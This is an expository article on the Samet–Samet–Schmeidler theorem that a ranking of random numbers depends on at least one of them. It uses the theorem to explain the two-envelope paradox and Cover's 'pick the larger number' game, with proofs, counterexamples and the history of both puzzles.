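# Samet, Samet and Schmeidler's theorem behind the two-envelope puzzles

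## What the theorem says and why it is true

Two-envelope puzzles are probability problems about comparing two unknown numbers when a person can look at only one of them. *One Observation behind Two-Envelope Puzzles*, by Dov Samet, Iddo Samet and David Schmeidler (*American Mathematical Monthly*, April 2004), proves a theorem that covers two of these puzzles. The theorem is that the order of several random numbers must be statistically dependent on at least one of them, unless the order never varies.

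In the first puzzle, two envelopes hold money, one twice as much as the other. A participant receives one at random and may swap it for the other. Whatever amount x she imagines finding in hers, the other seems equally likely to hold 2x or x/2, which averages 1.25x. Swapping therefore looks profitable, even though nothing distinguishes the envelopes.

In the second puzzle, someone writes two different numbers on two slips of paper. A player looks at one slip, picked at random, and guesses whether its number is the larger. The player can use a method that is right more than half the time, whatever the two numbers are. This is surprising, because seeing one number seems to give no information about whether the other is larger.

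### Random variables, priors and rankings

A random variable is a number whose value is uncertain and is described by a probability distribution. If you roll a red die and a blue die, the number on each is a random variable that takes each value from 1 to 6 with probability 1/6. The prior is the distribution a person starts with before seeing anything. For the dice, it gives each of the 36 possible pairs probability 1/36. In the envelope puzzle, it is the distribution of the amounts before anyone opens an envelope. The ranking is the order of the numbers from largest to smallest, with ties allowed. The dice have three possible rankings: red higher (probability 15/36), blue higher (15/36) and a tie (6/36).

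Two quantities are independent when learning the value of one does not change the probabilities of the other. The dice are independent, but the ranking depends on the red die. A red 6 raises the probability that red is higher from 15/36 to 5/6, and a red 1 lowers it to zero.

Anyone who sees both dice knows the ranking. The theorem concerns what a person learns about it from one number alone. A fact about two quantities can be independent of each of them taken singly. For example, two fair coins show the same face with probability 1/2, and seeing either coin alone leaves that probability unchanged, although seeing both settles the question. Samet and colleagues proved that the ranking of two numbers can never be independent of each number in this way.

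### The statement

If each of n random variables X1, ..., Xn is independent of their ranking, then the ranking is constant with probability 1. So unless the order is fixed, at least one of the numbers carries information about it. This holds whether the numbers are whole or fractional, bounded or unbounded, dependent or independent, and even if their averages are infinite.

The theorem makes an exception for a fixed order. If the second number is always the first plus ten, for example, the second is always larger, so seeing either number gives no information about the order.

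The theorem's "at least one" cannot be strengthened to "each". Suppose someone puts $4 or $8 into envelope O, with equal probability, and then tosses a fair coin, putting double that amount into envelope T on heads and half of it on tails. The amount in O gives no information about which envelope holds more, because the coin decides that afterwards. By the theorem, the amount in T must then be informative. T holds $8 or $16 on heads and $2 or $4 on tails, so opening it always reveals which envelope holds more.

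An informative number also need not be informative at every value. Suppose a dealer shuffles three cards numbered 1, 2 and 3 and deals two of them. If the first card is a 2, it is equally likely to be the larger or the smaller. But a 1 is always the smaller and a 3 is always the larger, so which card is larger is not independent of the first card's number.

### The proof for two numbers

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that the ranking of X1 and X2 is not constant, and that each of the two numbers is nevertheless independent of it. Let B be the event X1 > X2 and let C be its complement, X1 ≤ X2, which includes ties. Both events have positive probability, if necessary after the two numbers swap names. (If B had probability zero, a ranking that varies would have to vary between X1 < X2 and a tie, and the swap turns X1 < X2 into B.)

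Now choose any number a. Let H1 be the event X1 ≥ a and H2 the event X2 ≥ a, and look at "H1 without H2", where X1 reaches a and X2 falls short of it. In that event X1 is the larger number, so the whole event lies inside B. Also, within B, X1 reaches a whenever X2 does. The part of B in which X1 reaches a therefore splits into two pieces that do not overlap: the part in which X2 reaches a as well, and H1 without H2. Subtracting gives

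P(H1 without H2) = P(B and H1) − P(B and H2).

This is where the assumption of independence comes in. X1 is independent of the ranking, so P(B and H1) = P(B)P(H1), and likewise for X2. Hence

P(H1 without H2) = P(B)[P(H1) − P(H2)].

The same reasoning inside C, where X2 reaches a whenever X1 does, gives

P(H2 without H1) = P(C)[P(H2) − P(H1)].

The two brackets are negatives of each other, and P(B) and P(C) are both positive. If the brackets were nonzero, one right-hand side would be negative, which is impossible for a probability. So the probabilities on the left-hand sides are both zero. For any a, there is no chance that one number is at least a while the other is less than a.

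The dice show how strong the independence assumption is. When a = 4, each die shows 4 or more with probability 1/2, so the bracket is zero and the formula implies that red can never show 4 or more while blue shows 3 or less. But this happens a quarter of the time. The formula fails because the ranking of the dice depends on each die's number.

The last step combines the different values of a. Whenever X1 and X2 differ, some rational number (a fraction of whole numbers) is greater than the smaller of them and no greater than the larger. The event that X1 and X2 differ is therefore the union, over all rational a, of events that each have probability zero. The rational numbers are countable, meaning they can be listed first, second, third and so on, and a union of countably many events of probability zero has probability zero. So X1 and X2 are equal with probability 1. This contradicts the positive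 probability of B, the event that X1 is strictly larger.

The result for more than two numbers follows from applying the two-number case to each pair. The full ranking determines the order of every pair, so a number that is independent of the full ranking is also independent of each pair's order. Each pair's order is therefore constant with probability 1. Since there are only finitely many pairs and their orders together determine the full ranking, the full ranking is also constant with probability 1.

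### Why the last step needs countable additivity

Samet and colleagues remark in a footnote that they need countable additivity, a standard axiom of probability theory, only for the union over the rational numbers. Under this rule, if no two of countably many events can happen together, the probability that one of them happens is the sum of their separate probabilities. Finite additivity is the weaker rule that requires this only for finitely many events.

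The theorem is false if we assume only the weaker rule, finite additivity. Gardner and Price constructed a counterexample with the envelopes in mind in *Translation Invariance and Finite Additivity in a Probability Measure* (2002). They define the probability of a set of natural numbers as the limit, as n grows, of the share of the numbers from 1 to n that belong to the set. The even numbers get probability 1/2. Each single number gets probability 0, while all of them together get 1, so countable additivity fails. Moving a set up or down the number line by a fixed amount leaves its probability unchanged.

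We can now choose N with Gardner and Price's probability, put 2^N dollars into envelope O, and toss the coin as before, so that envelope T receives 2^(N+1) dollars on heads and 2^(N−1) on tails. O is uninformative, as it was with $4 and $8, but now T is uninformative too. Shifting N up or down by one leaves all probabilities unchanged, so the amount in T has the same distribution on heads as on tails. Each amount is therefore independent of the ranking, even though the ranking varies with the coin toss.

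Every earlier step of the proof holds for these envelopes. For any given a, the probability that a separates the two amounts is zero, because a separates them for at most two values of N. Yet the two amounts always differ, so some rational a always separates them. The union of these countably many events of probability zero therefore has probability 1, which only countable additivity rules out.

Gardner and Price's probability is not defined for every set. They describe a set whose share swings between 1/11 and 10/11 for ever and so has no limit. However, a tool called a Banach limit can extend the probability to all sets of natural numbers while keeping it finitely additive and unchanged by shifts, so the counterexample still holds.

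How much this matters depends on whether rational belief has to be countably additive. In *Finite Additivity, Complete Additivity, and the Comparative Principle*, Seidenfeld, Kadane and colleagues (2023) describe this as a longstanding debate. Howson recounts in *Beyond Finite Additivity* that the probabilist Bruno de Finetti rejected countable additivity because it forbids a fair lottery with a countable infinity of tickets, such as the choice of N above. Howson himself defended a much weaker rule that also forbids such a lottery, so the counterexample would be inadmissible on his view too, but he left open whether to adopt countable additivity in full.

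In the blog post *The point of paradox* (John Q, 2004), the economist John Quiggin put the two-envelope puzzle among the paradoxes of probabilities that are finitely but not countably additive. The philosopher Brian Weatherson replied in the comments that requiring countable additivity does not by itself resolve the puzzle, because John Broome had found a countably additive distribution of the amounts in the envelopes that still produces a paradox.

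### Gill's theorem for symmetric pairs

The participant in either puzzle has no reason to treat one number differently from the other. This symmetry allows a stronger result with a shorter proof, which the statistician Richard Gill gives in the two-page *TEP* (Gill 2011) and at greater length in *Anna Karenina and The Two Envelopes Problem* (Gill 2021). He assumes that X1 and X2 differ with probability 1 and that their joint distribution stays the same when they are swapped.

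Suppose first that both numbers have finite averages. In the cases where X1 is the larger, X1 − X2 is positive, so over those cases the average of X1 exceeds the average of X2. By symmetry, the average of X2 when X2 is the smaller equals the average of X1 when X1 is the smaller. Putting the two together,

average of X1 when it is the larger > average of X1 when it is the smaller.

A number whose average changes with the order is not independent of the order, and the proof is complete for finite averages.

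The comparison can fail when the averages are infinite. Ackermans (2025), in *Four Formal Versions of The Two-Envelope Paradox*, points out that when the amounts can be arbitrarily high, both conditional averages may be infinite, and then neither exceeds the other. Gill avoids this by first applying a bounded, strictly increasing function to both numbers, such as the arctangent, which maps the number line into the interval from −π/2 to π/2 without changing the order of any two numbers. The transformed numbers have finite averages, so the argument applies to them, and any dependence it establishes between the transformed number and the order also holds for the original number.

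Gill concludes, more strongly, that each number tends to be higher when it is the larger of the two. For every a, the probability that X1 exceeds a is at least as great when X1 is the larger number as when it is the smaller, and for some a it is strictly greater. In the three-card example, the first card is a 3 with probability 2/3 when it is the larger card and never when it is the smaller.

The size of the gap follows from the bookkeeping in the previous proof. Since each order has probability 1/2, symmetry gives

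P(X1 ≥ a when X1 is larger) − P(X1 ≥ a when X1 is smaller) = P(exactly one of the two numbers reaches a).

With the cards and a = 3, the right-hand side is the probability that the 3 is among the two cards dealt, which is 2/3. If the order were independent of X1, the left-hand side would be zero for every a, so no a would have a positive probability of separating the two numbers. Samet and colleagues showed that this is impossible.

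Gill's result is that, for any cut-off, the numbers below it are, taken together, the smaller of their pair at least half the time, and those at or above it are the larger at least half the time. He warns that a higher number is not always likelier to be the larger of its pair. Suppose the pair is {1, 2} or {3, 4}, with equal probability, in random order. Then a 2 is certainly the larger number and a 3 certainly the smaller.

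Gill's description of the 2004 theorem as "a weaker result in a more general situation" seems fair. Samet and colleagues do not assume symmetry, and without it the tendency Gill found can be reversed. For example, if the pair (X1, X2) is (1, 0) or (2, 3) with equal probability, X1 is the larger number when it is 1 and the smaller when it is 2. If we add symmetry to the 2004 theorem, it follows at once that both numbers are informative, since whatever is true of one is true of the other. The direction of the dependence still needs a separate argument.

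In the 2011 text, Gill also wrote that the only way to escape his conclusions is to assume improper distributions. An improper prior is a set of weights used as a prior even though their total is infinite, such as a weight of 1 on every power of 2, so it is not a probability distribution. Gardner and Price's construction is a second way to escape Gill's conclusions. Its total is 1, but it is not countably additive.

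### Who knew the result

Samet, Samet and Schmeidler first circulated the note, under the same title, as a six-page working paper dated 8 October 2003. In the published version, they wrote that both puzzles had been discussed extensively but that nobody had established a connection between them. They credit the puzzles themselves to others, attributing the guessing game to Thomas Cover and tracing its gist to a 1951 article by the statistician David Blackwell. Gill's history of the envelope paradox lists the same article as a "highly disguised" early appearance of that paradox. Blackwell's article may therefore be a precursor of both puzzles, though neither Gill nor Samet and colleagues say that Blackwell connected them.

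Gill wrote that Samet and colleagues seemed to be the only mathematicians writing in English on the envelope problem who knew the general theorem. He added that Olle Häggström knew it too, and pointed to Häggström's books on probability, published in Swedish in 2004 and in German in 2006.

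## Switching between envelopes that differ by a factor of two

The participant in the first puzzle can set out her argument for swapping in five lines:

1. Let x be the amount in my envelope.
2. I hold the smaller amount with probability 1/2 and the larger with probability 1/2.
3. So, whatever x is, the other envelope is equally likely to hold 2x or x/2.
4. On average, the other envelope therefore holds (1/2)(2x) + (1/2)(x/2) = 1.25x.
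5. This is more than x for every x, so I should swap without looking.

After swapping, she can go through the same five lines about her new envelope and swap back, and so on for ever.

The average in line 4 is a conditional expectation, the average of one quantity given the observed value of another. Gill points out that she can use it without observing anything, because if she would want to swap whatever amount she saw, she may as well swap without looking. The weak point is line 3, the even-odds premise. Line 2 is true because chance decided which envelope she got, but it gives a probability across all the amounts she might hold, and line 3 applies that probability to each amount separately.

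### From neckties to envelopes

The puzzle predates its envelope version. In *The Other Person's Envelope is Always Greener* (1989), the economist Barry Nalebuff quotes a version from Maurice Kraitchik's *Mathematical Recreations* of 1942. Two men each claim to have the finer necktie. A third man decides which is finer, and the winner must give his tie to the loser. Each man reasons that he may lose his own tie but may also win a better one, so the game favours him. Kraitchik also gave a version with purses, in which the man with more pennies gives them all to the other.

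J. E. Littlewood's *A Mathematician's Miscellany* (1953) contains a card version of the puzzle, which Littlewood attributed to the physicist Erwin Schrödinger. An infinite pack has one card with 0 and 1 on its two sides, ten cards with 1 and 2, a hundred with 2 and 3, and so on. Two players look at opposite sides of a card drawn at random. If a player sees a number n that is 1 or more, ten times as many cards have n + 1 on the back as have n − 1. Both players therefore expect to be looking at the lower number. Littlewood called the pack a "monstrous hypothesis", and it is an early example of an improper prior.

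According to Gill, the envelope version of the puzzle appeared in the late 1980s. The statistician Sandy Zabell heard it from Steve Budrys of the Odesta corporation, and it reached Nalebuff through the economist Hal Varian. Samet and colleagues appear to be mistaken in crediting the factor-of-two version to Kraitchik, since the passages Nalebuff quotes from him mention only neckties and pennies, with no factor of two.

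### Why the even-odds premise fails

Let X1 be the amount in the participant's envelope and X2 the amount in the other. Under the even-odds premise, X1 is the smaller with probability 1/2 whatever its value, so X1 is independent of the ranking. The same reasoning applies to the other envelope, so X2 is also independent of the ranking. But the ranking is not constant, since either amount can be the smaller, and by the theorem no pair of random variables can meet all three conditions.

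Nalebuff credits Zabell with an older refutation, based on the prior that the premise requires. When she imagines seeing 32, the odds are even only if the pairs (16, 32) and (32, 64) were equally likely beforehand. For the odds to be even at 64 as well, (32, 64) and (64, 128) must have been equally likely, and so on without end in both directions. Infinitely many pairs would then have the same probability, and their total would be infinite if that probability is positive and zero if it is zero. Neither total is 1, so equal weights on all the pairs form an improper prior.

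For amounts that vary continuously, Nalebuff concluded, in a close variant of the puzzle, that the prior would need a constant density (probability per dollar) from zero to infinity. Gill objects that the logarithm of the amount has to be spread evenly instead, which makes the density proportional to 1/x. In his example, the smaller amount is spread evenly between 1 and some large N, so the larger amount is spread evenly between 2 and 2N at half the density. If the participant sees an amount between 2 and N, it is the smaller one with probability 2/3, so a flat prior does not give even odds.

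Samet and colleagues note that the older argument requires the amounts to be countable or to have densities, while theirs does not. For the factor of two alone, this added generality is a small gain. Gill later gave a doubling argument that needs neither assumption. If the odds were even at every amount, the smaller amount and its double would have the same distribution. The smaller amount would then be as likely to lie between 1 and 2 as between 2 and 4, or between 4 and 8, and so on, which is impossible.

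The theorem's greater advantage is that it does not use the factor of two. Kraitchik's purses can hold any numbers of pennies, so no chain of doublings connects them. The theorem still shows that no prior can make each man's chance of having the fuller purse the same whatever he finds in his own. Samet and colleagues put more weight on the fact that their argument is about learning from an observation. On their account, the participant's mistake is to suppose that she could look into either envelope and learn nothing about which holds more.

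### Ten equally likely pairs

An example with a proper prior shows where the five lines go wrong. Suppose the envelopes hold one of the ten pairs (1, 2), (2, 4), (4, 8), ..., (512, 1024), each with probability 1/10, and the participant gets one of the two envelopes at random.

| Amount in her envelope | Probability | Chance that it is the smaller | Average gain from switching | Gain × probability |
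|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/20 | 1 | 1 | 0.05 |
| 2, 4, ..., 512 | 1/10 each | 1/2 | a quarter of the amount | 25.55 in total |
| 1024 | 1/20 | 0 | −512 | −25.6 |

For nine of the eleven amounts, which together have probability 9/10, the other envelope is equally likely to hold double or half. A participant who opens her envelope and finds 32 should switch, because she gains 8 on average. The amounts below 1024 contribute 25.6 to the average gain from switching. The 1/20 chance of holding 1024 and losing 512 subtracts 25.6, so switching without looking gains nothing on average.

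The theorem therefore allows even odds at almost every amount, but not at all of them. With twenty pairs instead of ten, the odds are even with probability 19/20. There is a 1/40 chance of holding the largest amount, 1,048,576, and losing half of it by switching. This contributes an average loss of 13,107.2, which again exactly equals the average gain from switching at the other amounts. Adding more pairs makes this loss less likely but larger when it happens.

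If a second person holds the other envelope and both must agree to swap, the top amount prevents every trade. Nalebuff reports this argument from Edward Norton, a graduate student, and credits the technique to Varian. In the ten-pair example, whoever holds 1024 refuses. Someone holding 512 then knows that a willing partner can only have 256, so she refuses too. The same reasoning applies to 256, 128 and so on down to 2. Someone holding 1 would trade, but the other person has 2 and refuses.

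### Priors that come close to independence

Gill asked which priors make the order almost independent of the amount in the participant's envelope. He considered sequences of priors for the smaller amount, M, along which the odds approach even at all but a vanishing share of amounts. He proved that this happens exactly when the distributions of M and 2M become indistinguishable, meaning that the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same set of amounts shrinks to zero. In the ten-pair example this difference is 1/10, because only M can be 1 and only 2M can be 1024.

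Such priors become extremely spread out. Gill showed that the probability that M falls below any fixed fraction of its average tends to 1. With a hundred pairs starting at (1, 2), the smaller amount is less than a hundredth of its average with probability 0.87. He concluded that a participant who knows almost nothing about the amounts can accept lines 3 and 4 as approximately correct, and that the argument fails at line 5 because averages are no guide to action under such a prior. This conclusion seems stronger than the finite examples require, since with ten or a hundred pairs, averages give the right answer, a gain of zero, as long as the calculation includes the top amount.

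Gill also conjectured a full description of the priors that come close. Any amount can be written as 2 raised to a whole-number exponent, times a multiplier that is at least 1 and less than 2. For instance, 40 is 2⁵ × 1.25. Gill conjectured that the order becomes nearly independent of the amount exactly when the exponent of M becomes nearly uniform over all the whole numbers, including negative ones, and nearly independent of the multiplier. He left the conjecture open and called it ill-posed as it stands, because no probability distribution is uniform over all the whole numbers and he had no definition of what it means to approach uniformity.

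### When a coin fills the second envelope

In all these examples both amounts are informative, because chance decides which envelope the participant gets. Only the second amount is informative when a coin toss instead decides whether the second envelope gets double the first amount (heads) or half of it (tails), as with envelopes O and T earlier. In the version Nalebuff published, the first envelope goes to Ali and the second to Baba.

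Suppose Ali's amount, X1, is 1, 2, 4 or 8 with equal probability. X1 is independent of the order, so the even-odds premise is true for Ali at every amount. She gains on average by switching, because her envelope holds 3.75 on average and Baba's holds 4.6875, which is 1.25 times as much.

Baba is equally likely to have the smaller or the larger amount only if he finds 2 or 4. If he finds 1/2 or 1, he certainly has the smaller amount, and if he finds 8 or 16, he certainly has the larger. If he always swapped, he would lose 0.9375 on average, and Ali would gain the same amount.

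Nalebuff adds that Ali's gain depends on Baba always being willing to trade. If Baba looks first and refuses whenever he holds 8 or 16, Ali loses an average of 0.5625 per game on the remaining trades.

### Does x change its meaning?

The 1.25x formula is therefore sometimes correct, and many philosophers have tried to explain when. *Using Variables Within the Expectation Formula* (Schwitzgebel and Dever, 2004) gives two conditions for using an unknown amount x in such a formula. The amount must have the same average in each case the formula combines, and the payoff in each case must be a linear function of x, such as 2x or x/2. Ali's amount averages 3.75 whether the coin lands heads or tails, so her calculation is sound.

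The participant's amount fails this test. In the ten-pair example, her envelope averages 102.3 if it holds the smaller amount and 204.6 if it holds the larger, so the x in "2x" is lower on average than the x in "x/2". When these averages replace x, the other envelope's expected amount is (1/2)(2 × 102.3) + (1/2)(204.6/2) = 153.45, the same as her own.

Ackermans develops a similar diagnosis by treating x as a unit of measurement. The ratio of the other envelope's amount to the participant's is 1.25 on average. But the reverse ratio also averages 1.25, so she cannot use these ratios to decide which envelope to take. Lawrence Waldman, one of Nalebuff's readers, had noticed the same thing in percentages. When two people swap 10 for 20, one gains 100% and the other loses 50%, so the average percentage gain is positive even though the total amount of money is unchanged. The total in both envelopes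 is a safe unit when its average is finite, because that average is the same whichever envelope holds more. Measured in this unit, each envelope holds one half on average.

Ackermans also considers a participant who lets x be the actual, unknown amount in her envelope and assumes the other can hold only 2x or x/2. Each has probability 1/2 and the average is 1.25x, but this calculation ignores her uncertainty about x, which matters because the possible gains and losses depend on x. In the ten-pair example, she gains 1 by switching from 1 and loses 512 by switching from 1024.

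Gill replies that the two diagnoses identify the same dependence. Probabilists object that the chance of holding the smaller amount varies with x, and philosophers object that x varies with whether it is the smaller. Independence is symmetric, so both objections describe the same fact. The ten-pair example supports him. Each amount from 2 to 512 is as likely when hers is the smaller as when it is the larger, so the whole gap of 102.3 between the two averages comes from 1 and 1024, the only amounts at which the odds are not even.

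But Schwitzgebel and Dever's condition is weaker than independence, because it concerns only averages. Suppose the first envelope gets 2 if a coin lands heads, and 1 or 3 with equal probability if it lands tails. The second envelope again gets double the first amount on heads and half on tails. The first amount averages 2 either way, so switching without looking gains 25% on average, even though anyone who looks inside the first envelope learns how the coin landed. So refuting the even-odds premise alone does not refute every argument for 1.25. In the original puzzle, the condition fails because the envelope is chosen at random. If the averages are finite, her envelope holds exactly twice as much on average when it is the larger as when it is the smaller, so the averages cannot be equal.

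### Are the amounts random variables?

In *The Relentless Two-Envelope Conundrum*, the econometrician Aris Spanos (2025) rejects the usual set-up. He argues that the observed amount x stands for two different unknown values, θ and 2θ, so the amounts in the envelopes are "ill-defined random variables" and the probabilities in line 3 are spurious. He redefines each amount as θ or 2θ with probability 1/2. Each envelope is then worth 1.5θ on average, so the participant should be indifferent. He had made the same objection in *The Two Envelope Problem* (Spanos 2013), where he traced the fallacy to people reversing "x is θ or 2θ, each with probability 1/2" into "θ is x or x/2, each with probability 1/2".

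A revised version of *The Relentless Two-Envelope Conundrum* (2026) adds that nobody has derived the usual probabilities from a joint distribution of the two amounts. This is a fair complaint about line 3. The theorem explains why nobody has done so, because no joint distribution makes the other envelope equally likely to hold more or less for every possible amount in each envelope.

The amounts can still be random variables. In the ten-pair example they have a joint distribution with twenty equally likely outcomes. The revised paper also argues that the second amount would have to be a function of the first, and that a rule which sends x to both x/2 and 2x is not a function. But two random variables need not be functions of each other, as a pair of dice shows. The theorem also applies to Spanos's own model. A constant counts as a random variable, as Gill notes, so a fixed θ amounts to a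 prior that puts all its weight on one pair. The amount in an envelope then completely determines whether it is the smaller one, since an envelope with θ in it always holds the smaller amount.

Spanos says that whether the player sees the amount makes no difference to his main argument. But a player who knows the prior in the ten-pair example should switch at 32 and keep 1024, and Spanos's model cannot represent this difference because it contains only θ and 2θ.

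### Smullyan's version without probabilities

The logician Raymond Smullyan stated the puzzle without probability in *Satan, Cantor, and Infinity* (1992). Gill summarises his two arguments. In the first, the player has an amount A and will either gain A or lose A/2 by swapping, so the possible gain is greater than the possible loss. In the second, the envelopes hold X and 2X, and the player will either gain X or lose X by swapping, so the possible gain and loss are equal.

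The theorem does not apply here, because neither argument uses probabilities. Gill's short answer is that "gain" and "loss" mean different things in the two arguments. In the second argument, if the envelopes hold 16 and 32, a player with 16 would gain 16 by switching and a player with 32 would lose 16. The first argument fixes only the player's own amount. A player with 32 could then lose 16 or gain 32, but the gain requires a different pair, in which the other envelope holds 64.

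## Guessing which of two numbers is larger

The information theorist Thomas Cover (1987), in *Pick the Largest Number*, posed the second puzzle, in which a player reads one of two slips of paper and guesses whether its number is larger. A blind guess is right half the time, and Cover wrote that it "seems absurd" that the player could do better. Diamond (2018), in *A Generalized Cover's Problem*, cites Cover's own solution, which is to compare the number on the slip with a random number, although Gill wrote that Cover did not give the answer.

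In *On the Translation Parameter Problem for Discrete Variables* (1951), Blackwell had studied a statistical problem that contains a version of this game. A statistician wants to know a fixed number h, but sees only h plus a random error whose distribution she knows. Suppose the error is 0 or 1 with equal probability and she sees an 8. Then h is 8 or 7, so she must decide whether 8 is the smaller or the larger of h and h + 1. If she always assumes the error is 0, she is right half the time, whatever h is. Blackwell gave two examples in which some other estimate is never worse than the standard one and is sometimes better. Samet and colleagues identify one of these examples, which Blackwell solved with a threshold, as a special case of Cover's puzzle.

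Some mathematicians therefore credit Blackwell with the whole idea, as does American Scientist's *Knowing When to Stop* (2009). Stein writes in *Using the Cover Guessing Game Strategy to Predict the Results* (2026) that the game is now more widely known as Blackwell's Bet.

### Why a random threshold wins

Samet and colleagues treat the puzzle as a zero-sum game, in which one player wins exactly when the other loses. The chooser picks two different numbers, which he may draw from any probability distribution. A fair coin decides which one the guesser sees, and she wins if she correctly says whether it is the larger. In a threshold strategy, she fixes a number t in advance and calls the number she sees the larger one if it is at least t, and the smaller one otherwise.

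Claim 1 of the note describes how a fixed threshold t does against a fixed pair of numbers, such as 3 and 7. With t = 5, the guesser calls 3 the smaller and 7 the larger, so she wins whichever she sees. With t = 2, she calls either number the larger and wins only if she sees the 7. With t = 10, she calls either number the smaller and wins only if she sees the 3. In general, she always wins if t is greater than the smaller number and no greater than the larger. Otherwise she wins half the time.

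The guesser does not know where the numbers are, so she cannot place t between them on purpose. Claim 2 states that she can draw t at random instead, from a distribution that gives every interval a positive probability. A normal distribution (the bell curve) will do. Let Q be the probability that t separates the chooser's two numbers. Then she wins with probability

Q × 1 + (1 − Q) × 1/2 = 1/2 + Q/2,

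which is more than 1/2 for every pair. The published note prints 1/2 + Q. This must be a slip, because it would give a probability above 1 whenever Q is more than 1/2. The argument needs only that Q is positive, so the slip does no harm. Gnedin (2012), in *Which is the Larger Number?*, derives the correct formula.

If t comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 10, it falls between 3 and 7 with probability 0.14, and the guesser wins with probability 0.57. If the numbers are 1003 and 1007, her probability of winning exceeds 0.5 by less than 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰. A guesser who suspected that the numbers were near 1,000 could centre the distribution on 1005 and win with probability 0.58.

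Gill describes the random number, t, as a surrogate for the hidden one. The guesser never finds out whether t lies between the two numbers. She is always right when it does and right half the time when it does not, so her overall chance of being right is greater than one half.

The chooser can even supply the threshold. *Guess the Larger Number* (Gnedin, 2016) describes a variant in which the chooser writes three different numbers on cards and shuffles them. The guesser turns over two cards and must say whether the second number is larger than the third, which she cannot see. If she uses the first number as her threshold, she wins with probability 2/3, whatever the three numbers are. The first card is the middle number one time in three, so Q is 1/3.

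Diamond generalises the method to any function f that rises strictly with x and stays between 0 and 1. A guesser who sees x says it is the larger number with probability f(x). If the smaller number is s and the larger is l, she is right with probability f(l) when she sees l and 1 − f(s) when she sees s. The average of these two probabilities is 1/2 + (f(l) − f(s))/2. Using a random threshold t is the special case in which f(x) is the probability that t is at most x.

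Samet and colleagues consider only threshold strategies, although they note that a guesser could use other rules. Gnedin proved, under a mild continuity condition, that the guesser loses nothing by using only threshold strategies. A rule wins with probability above 1/2 against every pair of numbers exactly when its probability of calling x the larger rises strictly with x. A rule that no other rule improves on wins exactly as often as some random threshold.

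### Claim 3 and the even-odds premise

Claim 3 concerns the chooser. It states that he cannot draw his numbers X1 and X2 from any distribution that has both of these properties:

- (a) each number is the larger with probability 1/2;
- (b) each number is independent of which one is larger.

Suppose that he could, and that the guesser uses a fixed threshold t. If she sees X1, she wins when it is the larger and at least t, or the smaller and below t. By (a) and (b), the probability of this is

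(1/2)P(X1 ≥ t) + (1/2)P(X1 < t) = 1/2.

The same holds if she sees X2. Every fixed threshold would then win exactly half the time, and so would a random one. But by Claim 2, a suitable random threshold wins more than half the time against every pair, and therefore on average over the pairs the chooser might draw. This is a contradiction, so no such distribution exists.

The averaging in this proof needs countable additivity, as the general proof did, because under finite additivity alone an advantage that is positive for every pair can still average zero. Gnedin cites a result by Lane and Sudderth that finitely additive probabilities allow the chooser an ideal strategy of this kind.

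Claim 3 alone refutes the even-odds premise in the envelope puzzle, under which the two amounts would have both properties. If the premise were true, no threshold could help the participant guess whether she had the larger amount. A random threshold does help, so the premise is false.

The full theorem also covers uneven odds, where the game gives no immediate contradiction. Suppose X1 is the larger with probability p, and each number is again independent of the order. A fixed threshold then wins with probability

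1/2 + (p − 1/2)[P(X1 ≥ t) − P(X2 ≥ t)].

If p is above 1/2 and X1 tends to be higher than X2, this is more than 1/2, which is consistent with Claim 2. The guesser's success depends only on the total probability that t separates the numbers. The general proof also rules out uneven odds, by treating separately the cases where only X1 reaches t and the cases where only X2 does. The theorem also covers more than two numbers and allows ties, which the game forbids.

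### Why the slip must be picked at random

Claim 3 allows one of the two numbers to be uninformative, and a chooser who controls which number the guesser sees can exploit this. In Gnedin's simplest example, the chooser shows her a 0 and tosses a coin to decide whether the hidden number is 1 or −1. She could tell the order from the hidden number, but she sees only the 0, so she is right half the time whatever rule she uses.

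Choosing which number to show can make a large difference even when the chooser doesn't pick the numbers. Suppose a computer draws two numbers independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. If a coin flip decides which one the guesser sees, she can guess that it is the larger when it is above 1/2 and the smaller otherwise. Half the time the numbers fall on opposite sides of 1/2 and she is always right. The rest of the time she is right half the time, so she wins with probability 3/4 overall. But if the chooser always shows her the number closer to 1/2, the hidden number is equally likely to be higher or lower, and Gnedin points out that she can do no better than 1/2.

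A coin is unnecessary if the numbers are already symmetric. Stein considers two runs of the same experiment, such as two spins of a roulette wheel. A guesser who sees the first result can predict whether the second will be higher with a better than 1/2 chance of being right, even before the second run takes place. In one of Stein's examples, the possible results are 2, 4, 6, 14 and 18, with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. When there is no tie, a guesser who uses a threshold of 3 is right five times out of six, because 3 separates two thirds of the untied pairs and she is right on half of the rest.

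If the two experiments differ, the first result may be useless. Stein gives a case in which the first result is 6 or 11, and the second is 3, 5, 12 or 16 with probabilities 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.4. Whether the first result is 6 or 11, the second is smaller with probability 1/2, so no threshold helps.

### How small the chooser can make the advantage

The guesser's advantage is positive against every pair of numbers, but it has no guaranteed minimum. As American Scientist points out, if the chooser knows that she draws t from a normal distribution, he can make her advantage as small as he likes by writing two numbers very close together.

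Gnedin calls it a common fallacy that choosing close numbers is a good strategy. Game theorists judge a strategy by how it does against an opponent who knows it, and a guesser who knows that the chooser always writes 3 and 3.001 wins every time. Randomising between close pairs may not help. Suppose the chooser draws a whole number j and writes 3j and 3j + 1. The numbers differ by only 1, but the smaller one is always a multiple of 3, so a guesser who knows the method wins every time. Drawing the two numbers independently from a continuous distribution is also poor, because the guesser can use the median as her threshold and win with probability 3/4. The chooser needs a method that leaves the odds nearly even at almost every number the guesser might see.

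He can do this by drawing k uniformly from the whole numbers 1 to N and writing k and k + 1. If the guesser sees a 1, it is certainly the smaller, and if she sees N + 1, it is certainly the larger. Each of these happens with probability 1/(2N). Any other number is equally likely to be the smaller or the larger. Even if she knows the method, she wins with probability at most

1/N + (1/2)(1 − 1/N) = 1/2 + 1/(2N).

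This is 0.55 for N = 10 and 0.505 for N = 100.

The ten equally likely envelope pairs, from (1, 2) to (512, 1024), are the case N = 10 with each whole number replaced by a power of 2, which does not change which number is larger. A participant who knows this prior can therefore guess correctly with probability 0.55 whether she has the larger amount, and her whole advantage comes from the amounts 1 and 1024. Multiplying the chooser's numbers by 1,000 also leaves their order unchanged, so a good strategy for the chooser can use numbers that are far apart.

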